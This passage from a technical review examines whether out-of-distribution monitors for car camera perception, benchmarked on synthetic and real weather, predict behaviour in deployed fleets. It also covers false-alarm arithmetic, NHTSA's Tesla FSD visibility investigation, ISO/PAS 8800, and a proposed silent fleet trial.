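The tests with the same name agree least. Real rain ranks the monitors almost exactly as real fog does, but its ranking is almost unrelated to that of synthetic rain. Eight monitors in four related pairs are too few to make the second decimal reliable or to support strong conclusions from the gap between 0.60 and 0.16. But the pattern for rain holds across all 19 backbones in the longer version of the paper, where real rain has a correlation of 0.84 with real fog and 0.24 with synthetic rain.

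The low correlations between synthetic and real weather could arise because the two test different abilities, or because the monitor was fitted on different data for each. For the synthetic sets, Keser and colleagues fitted the monitor on Cityscapes and used Cityscapes validation images as the ID set. For the four ACDC sets, according to their appendix, they refitted it on ACDC's own clear-weather images and used other clear ACDC images as the ID set, although the main text of the conference version reads as if Cityscapes was used for both. Refitting was sensible because it keeps the monitor from scoring well by recognising ACDC's camera, but it means that every comparison between synthetic and real weather also compares two fitting sets.

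To separate the two explanations, someone could add the synthetic rain and fog to ACDC's clear images and test the monitors already fitted on ACDC. If they ranked in the same order as on real rain, the fitting data would explain the disagreement. If not, the cause would be the rain itself, including the difference between a wet lens and a wet road.

The two object tests share the same fitting data and agree well, at 0.90, although one uses real hazards and the other uses objects inserted by a generative model. However, CLIP's FPR95 is slightly higher on the inserted objects than on the real ones, while Grounding DINO's is much lower. Inserted objects therefore seem acceptable for choosing between these monitors, but they seem to be a poor predictor of how many real hazards the chosen one will miss.

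### The case for synthetic corruptions

A larger study of perception networks gives a more favourable answer. Agnihotri and colleagues measured the mIoU of segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, first on Cityscapes images with the 15 common corruptions and then on ACDC's real adverse conditions. The networks cover 26 combinations of design and backbone, from a 2015 U-Net to designs published in 2023. These are the correlations across networks:

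| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real bad weather when comparing networks, so there is no need to film it for that purpose. The overall correlation is similar with other accuracy metrics, and slightly higher when each network is scored on its worst corruption instead of its average. The researchers note that synthetic fog and brightness are exceptions because they fail to reproduce the real conditions, but synthetic snow works well even though it looks quite different from real snow to a person.

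The exceptions are less puzzling given how the corruptions work. The brightness program makes an image brighter, so there is little reason to expect the result to resemble night. The fog program doesn't account for distance, so the figure of 0.35 doesn't apply to Foggy Cityscapes. Results with the frost program predict performance in real fog better than results with the fog program do, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to the real condition it can stand in for.

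The overall correlation of 0.76 also warrants some caution, because a U-Net from 2015 is likely to be worse than a recent network at everything, in any weather, and this alone would produce a positive correlation. Someone building a car chooses between good recent networks, whose scores lie closer together. If their scores on the corruptions were half as spread out, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would be about 0.50. Controlling for each network's accuracy in clear weather would show how much of the correlation remains.

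For shift monitors, the larger problem is that the study ranks networks by accuracy, whereas a monitor benchmark ranks monitors by detection. Good agreement on network accuracy doesn't imply agreement on monitor detection. Suppose every network loses ten points of mIoU in both synthetic and real snow. The networks keep the same order, so the correlation is perfect, but a monitor could still detect the synthetic snow by the uniform texture of its flakes and miss the real snow entirely.

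The two can even conflict. A network may cope well with snow because its late features barely change when snow falls. It would rank high for accuracy, but a monitor reading those features would have little to detect. To fill the gap, researchers would have to compute the same correlations for monitors instead of networks. The foundation-model benchmark's rank correlations do this on a small scale, and for rain they are far less encouraging.

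### SSD from first place to near chance

Rankings also conflict between studies. One of the clearest cases involves three detectors that Hell and colleagues compared in 2021. SSD and likelihood regret did better than an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and Christidis and colleagues describe SSD as the best of the three in that study, on synthetic footage with varying amounts of fog.

Two years later, Christidis and colleagues tested all three kinds of detector against their own monitor, with KITTI as the ID set. They also included an uncertainty method in which a second depth network learns from the first, as a student from a teacher. The table gives AUROC:

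| Detector | DDAD | Cityscapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor of Christidis and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| SelfOracle (autoencoder) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| SSD | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Teacher and student | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The autoencoder now beats both of the detectors that had beaten it, and SSD on Cityscapes is barely better than a coin toss.

The kind of shift accounts for some of this. Fog can make an image easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, whereas a foreign city contains many details that were not in its training images, so reconstruction errors should grow. This would explain why SelfOracle improved, but not why SSD failed.

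The table shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of OOD set. Its two columns share the same code, fitting data and ID set, but the last three detectors rank in opposite orders on Cityscapes and DDAD. Likelihood regret drops by 0.33, while the teacher-and-student method doesn't change. A reversal this large can therefore occur without any difference between laboratories.

Reimplementation may still explain why SSD trails the autoencoder on both datasets. Christidis and colleagues say they adapted the competing methods to their own setup, and they describe SSD as extracting features from depth maps, whereas Hell and colleagues evaluated it on camera data. If the 2023 version did receive depth maps, the two studies tested different monitors. The 2023 version would then have had no color or texture information, and depth maps of streets in different German cities may look much alike.

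The input size could also matter. The depth network takes images of 640 by 192 pixels, while Cityscapes frames are only twice as wide as they are high. Shrinking them without cropping would make every car look about 1.7 times too wide. A detector that measures distance between image features should detect this distortion, so an AUROC of 0.53 is even harder to explain by the shift alone.

These two studies can't show why their results disagree, because the shift, the ID set and the implementation all changed between them. The missing test would run one implementation of each detector on KITTI frames with added fog and on a foreign dataset, with the same KITTI frames as the ID set. If SSD won on fog and lost on the foreign dataset, both original results would be right. If it lost on both, the 2023 adaptation would be the more likely cause of the disagreement.

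### Distance-based detectors, strong and weak

The second conflict concerns a whole family of detectors. In the AST benchmark, published by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) as *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems*, distance-based detectors did best overall. In the foundation-model benchmark, a distance-based detector was among the worst. It scores a frame by its distance to the nearest training frames in feature space. Keser and colleagues ran it as one of seven established detectors on a segmentation network with a ResNet-50 backbone. These are some of their AUROC values:

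| Monitor | Real hazards | Inserted objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour, segmentation network | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm, segmentation network | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian mixture, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian mixture, CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Normalizing flow, Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

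The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Li, Zhang and colleagues ranked whole families of detectors on a mixture of weather and adversarial attacks, while the nearest-neighbour result comes from one detector on one network. A family can perform best on average even if one of its detectors fails on fog.

The features a detector uses probably matter more than the family it belongs to. Keser and colleagues also applied average cosine similarity, another score that compares a frame with the training frames, to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the same synthetic rain where the nearest-neighbour detector got 0.42. The two backbones have the same basic design, but the ResNet-50 was trained to classify photographs and the other to segment street scenes. Learning to label roads and cars may make a network less sensitive to small drops on the lens, which are irrelevant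 to that task. GradNorm, which uses the segmentation network's gradients, detects fog and rain almost perfectly, so that network still carries some information about the weather.

Implementation is harder to rule out. Detectors such as nearest neighbour were mostly designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. A segmentation network produces features and outputs for every part of the image, so whoever adapts a detector must choose how to condense them. Another adapted detector, which uses the energy score, has an AUROC of 0.49 or 0.50 on all four sets. Results that close to chance on such different shifts could mean that the score is useless here, or that condensing the output destroyed the signal.

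Some reversals remain even when the protocol stays fixed. GradNorm is excellent on fog and rain but slightly worse than chance on inserted objects, which Keser and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to changes that affect the whole image. The two ResNet-50 monitors with a Gaussian mixture also swap ranks, with CLIP's features better for unfamiliar objects and the ImageNet features better for synthetic weather. Both monitors use the same fitting data, ID set and scoring method, so this disagreement comes from what the two image models learned.

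The best scoring method depends on the features too. The table compares average similarity, a distance-type score, with a normalizing flow, a density score, on the two strongest image models. The figures from Keser and colleagues are FPR95, so lower is better:

| Shifted set | Grounding DINO, similarity | Grounding DINO, flow | CLIP, similarity | CLIP, flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted objects | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
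| Dense synthetic fog | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Real road hazards | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Real rain | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Real night | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

With Grounding DINO, the flow is better on every set, often by a wide margin. With CLIP, it is better on the two synthetic sets and worse on the three real ones. On real fog and snow, where CLIP does well with either score, the flow is ahead by 0.02 to 0.03. The smaller amount of ACDC data might have hurt the flow on rain and night, since the flow has far more parameters to fit than an average, but that can't explain the result on road hazards, where the fitting data were the usual Cityscapes images. A team using CLIP that chose its score by testing on inserted objects and synthetic fog would have installed the flow, and its monitor would then have missed 37% of the frames with real road hazards instead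 of 24%.

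## Whether benchmark results predict behaviour in deployed fleets

The best evidence that a benchmark score means something on the road would be a comparison with the same monitor's record in customers' cars. As of December 2026, no car maker, supplier or regulator has published one. In their table of sixteen monitors, Schotschneider and colleagues list only standard datasets and simulators as test data. Anyone who expects a good score to carry over to a fleet therefore has to accept four premises:

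1. The tested shifts resemble those the vehicles will meet.
2. The ID set covers normal variation among vehicles, cameras, roads and software versions.
3. The threshold keeps its error rates in service.
4. The flagged frames are those on which the deployed system gets worse.

### The shifts that vehicles meet

Driving benchmarks mostly test fog, rain, snow and darkness, which every large fleet will meet. Crash investigations partly support this choice of conditions. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining nine Tesla crashes in reduced visibility, and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gives glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of the conditions involved. Of these, only fog is among the 15 standard corruptions. According to the letter, wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness, which are among the most common shifts in benchmarks.

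Hodge and colleagues mention shifts unrelated to weather, such as camera mountings that degrade and vibrate, and a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. The German standards body DIN adds flawed updates and changing seasons in a plan for a specification on runtime monitoring. Such changes can take months. If a lens slowly hazes over, each frame looks almost like the one before, and perhaps none crosses the monitor's threshold. Comparing a car's average novelty score this month with its average when new could reveal the trend, but a benchmark that scores single frames doesn't test whether a monitor can detect it.

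Even when a benchmark includes the right condition, it may represent that condition poorly, as the weak agreement between synthetic and real rain suggests.

A benchmark's list of shifts arguably needn't be complete. A monitor fitted only on normal frames hasn't learned any particular shift, so one that detects many dissimilar shifts will probably detect some untested ones too, though this reasoning doesn't establish how many. Hodge and colleagues list estimating how often and how far a system will leave its design conditions as an open challenge.

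Even when the shifts are realistic, how often each one occurs can change which monitor does better. In the tests by Keser and colleagues, the Grounding DINO monitor with a normalizing flow missed 35% of frames with real rain and 16% of those with real road hazards. The CLIP monitor missed 22% and 37%. With equal weights, Grounding DINO does better, with an average miss rate of 25.5% against 29.5%. If a fleet met nine rain frames for every hazard frame, CLIP would do better, with a rate of 23.5% against 33.1%. An operator might still prefer Grounding DINO because a crate in the lane is more dangerous than a wet road. The benchmark average doesn't account for how often a fleet meets each shift or how dangerous it is.

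### Normal variation across a fleet

Held-out frames contain some normal variation, since traffic, streets and daylight differ between recordings. The closest thing to a test of whether this is enough is in Cheng (2020), *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, which took activation monitors of the type introduced in 2018 from traffic-sign and digit datasets to a race track at the supplier DENSO. A network there computed waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. The monitors raised too many false alarms, although the vehicle was in its intended conditions and nothing unusual was happening. Cheng attributes this partly to tiny changes in lighting during the day, and calls a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving.

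One version of the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images and warns when a new value falls outside that range. Cheng's remedy was to widen the range before storing it. For each training image, the method computes how far every monitored neuron could move if the input, or the features at an earlier layer, changed by up to Δ. If a neuron ranges from 2.0 to 5.0 on the training images and the calculation widens this to 1.7 to 5.4, a value of 5.2 in evening light would trigger the old monitor but not the new one. Any input within Δ of a training image cannot raise an alarm.

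This cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. Some other monitors had no false alarms but rarely gave warnings. Cheng describes the evaluation as preliminary, and it used a laboratory track, so it shows that normal variation can disrupt a monitor but not how much variation a fleet would add.

Hardware can also vary within a fleet. The Tesla investigation covers model years from 2016 to 2026, and NHTSA asks for the hardware version of every car. Since a monitor's scores can also depend on which camera recorded a dataset, small differences between cameras could raise the novelty score in some cars and not in others. A fleet average would hide this. If 95 cars flag 1% of normal frames and five cars flag 81%, the average is 5%, which matches the benchmark rate even though the monitor is useless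 in those five cars.

A car maker can answer this objection better than a university can, because it can collect normal frames from its own cars in every region and season. But it would have to repeat the work after software updates. Retraining the perception network changes its activations even on identical frames, so the stored means and limits no longer describe normal driving. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) criticises monitors that read internal layers for ignoring this. The paper's own monitor uses conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and image contrast. It can keep learning when a new version of the network arrives, but it still needs examples of that version's errors.

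### From an error rate to alarms per hour

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At the threshold used to compute FPR95, a monitor flags 5% of normal frames, or about 1,800 false alarms in an hour of entirely normal driving.

Suppose now that 1% of the frames are shifted and FPR95 is 0.16, Grounding DINO's result on real road hazards. An hour contains 360 shifted frames, and the monitor flags 84% of them, or about 302. It also flags 5% of the 35,640 normal frames, or 1,782. Only 302 of 2,084 alarms are correct, which is about 14%. In general,

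share of alarms that are correct = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]

where p is the share of frames that are shifted, m is the share of shifted frames the monitor misses, and a is the share of normal frames it flags. With m = 0.16 and a = 0.05, the result depends strongly on p:

| Shifted frames | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 15,120 | 900 | 94% |
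| 10% | 3,024 | 1,620 | 65% |
| 1% | 302 | 1,782 | 14.5% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 1,798 | 1.7% |

The first row resembles a benchmark with ID and OOD sets of equal size. The other three rows are closer to what a car might encounter on most days. AUROC and FPR95 are the same in all four.

These figures count every flagged frame as a separate alarm, with no smoothing over time, and assume that both error rates carry over unchanged from the benchmark. A real system would probably wait for several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, a run of five falsely flagged frames would begin only about once in 90 hours of normal driving. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so false flags come in runs. If each run lasts 20 frames, the 1,800 flagged frames an hour form 90 runs, and waiting for five frames delays each alarm by about half a second without removing any.

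A car maker can reduce false alarms by setting a threshold that accepts more than 95% of normal frames. At Cheng's rate of 0.125%, a monitor checking 10 frames a second would raise 45 false alarms an hour without smoothing. A stricter threshold also misses more shifted frames, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many more. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of frames are shifted, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 0.85% of normal frames while still catching 84% of the shifted ones.

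Benchmarks are too small to verify much lower rates. A limit of one false alarm in ten hours would mean one in 360,000 frames. If a monitor flags none of the 500 Cityscapes validation images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 216 alarms an hour, because zero events in n independent trials put the 95% upper limit at about 3/n. Supporting the ten-hour limit this way would take about 1.1 million independent normal frames without an alarm. A fleet could supply that many frames, but the threshold would remain valid only while the distribution of scores on normal frames stayed the same.

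### Alarms and worse performance

Some evidence supports the fourth premise. When Keser and colleagues sorted Indian street images by novelty score, segmentation networks performed better on the less novel images. But a shift can leave performance intact, and Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat "OOD" and "unsafe" as the same thing. They add that most research looks at how unfamiliar data affects the machine-learning component, and rarely at how that effect carries through the rest of the system.

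The rest of the system can tolerate many of the network's errors. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, derives a requirement that a stop-sign detector find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, because the car sees the sign many times and doesn't need every frame. At a constant 20 metres a second and 10 frames a second, the car covers 80 metres in 40 frames, so the detector may miss the sign in two of them. A monitor that flagged those two frames would correctly identify the detector's errors, but the car would have no reason to react.

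Error-based labels address part of the objection, and Salvi and colleagues train their monitor on such labels. The monitor groups driving conditions, for example clear weather on a city street by day, and records how often the perception network fails in each group. On recordings of real driving, it increased safety more than the monitors they compared it with, while preserving the car's ability to complete its mission. Labels based on whether the planned path became unsafe reflect the whole car's behaviour more closely, but they depend on one particular car's tracker, planner and other sensors, which a public benchmark can't include.

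### The investigation into Tesla's warning system

The most detailed public record of a warning system's possible failures in service comes from US investigation EA26002 into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system, which requires a driver to supervise it. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the regulator opened this engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. An earlier stage began in October 2024 with four reported crashes, and NHTSA published the document closing that stage under the same title.

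When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded, and sent it to existing cars as an update. NHTSA is concerned that this software fails to detect such conditions or to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

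Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

The design of the detection system isn't public. In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe the algorithm and names two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the classification threshold, and the counts of true and false positives and negatives. These requests suggest that the components are classifiers trained on labelled examples of poor visibility, rather than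 novelty scores fitted on normal frames. The documents don't identify the system as an activation-based monitor, so the case is not a test of one. There is also no published benchmark score to compare with the crashes.

The crashes can't be used to calculate a miss rate. NHTSA selected them because something went wrong, and its documents don't include counts of the drives through fog on which the system warned in time or needlessly. An investigation also doesn't by itself mean that NHTSA has found a defect in the cars.

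The case is still relevant to the choice of metrics, because a late alarm can score well on a benchmark. Suppose a car drives into glare four seconds before it would hit something, or 40 frames at 10 frames a second. One monitor flags the first 20 frames and another the last 20. Both detect half of the shifted frames, but the first warns the driver four seconds before the collision and the second only two. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the time from when an obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from detection to the driver alert. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Those changes could affect how drivers respond even if the detection software stayed the same.

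NHTSA also asked Tesla about changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real cases. This is the trade-off in the third premise. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer this and seven other questions.

### What the standards require

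Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are most relevant to monitors in cars. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as a camera system that is unreliable in fog. It calls for manufacturers to set up a process to observe their vehicles in the field and address newly discovered hazards.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this to AI components. Its clause on operation covers technical safety measures in the vehicle, collecting field data, evaluating the risks found in that data, and retraining and re-approving networks. It also calls for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, the structured case that the AI system is safe enough. A shift monitor could be both a safety measure in the vehicle and a source of field data. The guidance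 also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a monitor that is a neural network needs its own safety evidence.

Neither document prescribes a benchmark, an OOD set or a minimum AUROC for a runtime monitor. ISO/PAS 8800 states that, given the range of applications and the pace of change, it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or product characteristics that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. It relies instead on an assurance argument specific to each project. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises what ISO/PAS 8800 requires for monitoring as defined processes. ISO's catalogue entry (2024) lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

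This flexibility leaves the manufacturer to set the hardest number. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions with a human as backup. Hawkins does it for stop signs, starting from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The same example has a step that rejects images with too little light, too much noise or dead pixels and can put the car into a safe state, but Hawkins doesn't give the permitted rate of wrong rejections needed to set a monitor's threshold.

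DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025) addresses monitoring directly but covers AI systems in general rather than perception in cars.

### Regression tests and weak monitors

A fixed benchmark suits regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The developer runs the old and new versions of the monitor on the same frames and inspects every changed alarm. If the total falls only slightly, from 900 to 880 flagged frames out of 1,000 foggy ones, the new version may still have lost 60 frames and gained 40, and the lost ones may all show low sun behind fog. The frames must be relevant enough that a sudden change deserves an explanation, but the benchmark does not have to predict a rate on the road. According to NHTSA, Tesla's internal documents often use the word "regressions" in connection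 with degradation detection, and the agency has asked the company to define the term.

Benchmarks are also more useful for rejecting monitors than for approving them. Poor monitors can pass because the test has easy shifts or lets them recognise the camera. As an invented example, suppose 40% of candidate monitors would work well in a fleet, and 95% of these and 60% of the rest pass the benchmark. A pass raises the probability that a monitor is good from 40% to only 51%, while a failure lowers it to 8%. The same asymmetry arises whenever good monitors nearly always pass and poor ones often pass too.

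However, good monitors don't always pass every test. CLIP detected real snow much better than synthetic lens flare, so a tester who required a good score on lens flare might have rejected a monitor that was useful on winter roads. Rejection is safest when the failed test is close to the intended use, such as real fog filmed through the production camera, and the tester has checked that the implementation works.

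### A silent trial across a fleet

Running monitors silently in customers' cars would provide the missing evidence. The monitor scores every frame and records its alarms, but doesn't send them to the driver or the driving software. A false alarm therefore can't cause a sudden stop, and the alarms can't alter the outcome that the study measures.

Before the trial, the researchers would fix each monitor's version and threshold and publish its benchmark scores. They would choose cars from different regions, with different camera types and software versions, and run the trial for at least a year to include every season. The versions should stay fixed throughout. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor whose logged violations help engineers improve the network. This is sensible in normal operation, but during a trial it would change the system being studied.

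Human reviewers would label the selected clips afterwards, without knowing whether the monitor had raised an alarm. They would judge the weather in each clip and whether the perception system had missed anything important. Later frames would help them, since a car that was hardly visible in fog at 80 metres may be obvious at 20. Some vehicles could also carry an extra lidar or radar as a reference.

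The reviewers must see clips without alarms as well as those with them, or they will never find the failures the monitor missed. Suppose the fleet records a million ten-second clips:

| Monitor | Clips | Clips labelled | Failures found | Estimated failures in all clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Silent | 980,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 4,900 |

The predictive value of an alarm, meaning the share of alarms that coincide with a failure, is 30%. The monitor catches 6,000 of an estimated 10,900 failures, or 55%. Salvi and colleagues use a standard formula for the margin of error of a share γ estimated from n cases, which at 95% confidence is

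Δ = 1.96 · √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

This gives 30% plus or minus 2.8 percentage points for the alarms and 0.5% plus or minus 0.31 points for the silent clips. The number of missed failures could therefore be between about 1,900 and 7,900, and the share of failures caught could be between 43% and 76%. The margins would be wider if many clips came from the same drives, so the researchers should sample drives first and then clips within them.

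Most of the labelling effort should therefore go to silent clips, especially those likely to contain a failure. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists signals that need no labels, such as the distance between recent and reference features or a drop in the network's confidence. Weather reports and wiper use could serve the same purpose. The researchers would label a larger share of the flagged clips and give each one less weight to compensate. They would also need to label a random sample of the remaining silent clips to find failures that the signals missed.

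Running many monitors on the same drives would test whether the benchmark predicts performance in deployed cars. Researchers could compare the monitors' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking in service, using predictive value, the share of failures caught and false alarms per hour. Eight monitors would be too few for a reliable correlation, as they were in the comparison of synthetic and real rain, but if the car saves its images, researchers can run dozens of monitors on the recorded drives afterwards.

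Supervising drivers will often take over when fog thickens, before the system fails. The perception network should keep running in the background after a takeover so that reviewers can still compare its output with what was on the road. A silent trial can't measure how drivers would respond to the alarms. Measuring that would take a second trial with audible or visible warnings, starting with the monitors whose false-alarm rate in the silent trial was low enough for drivers to tolerate.
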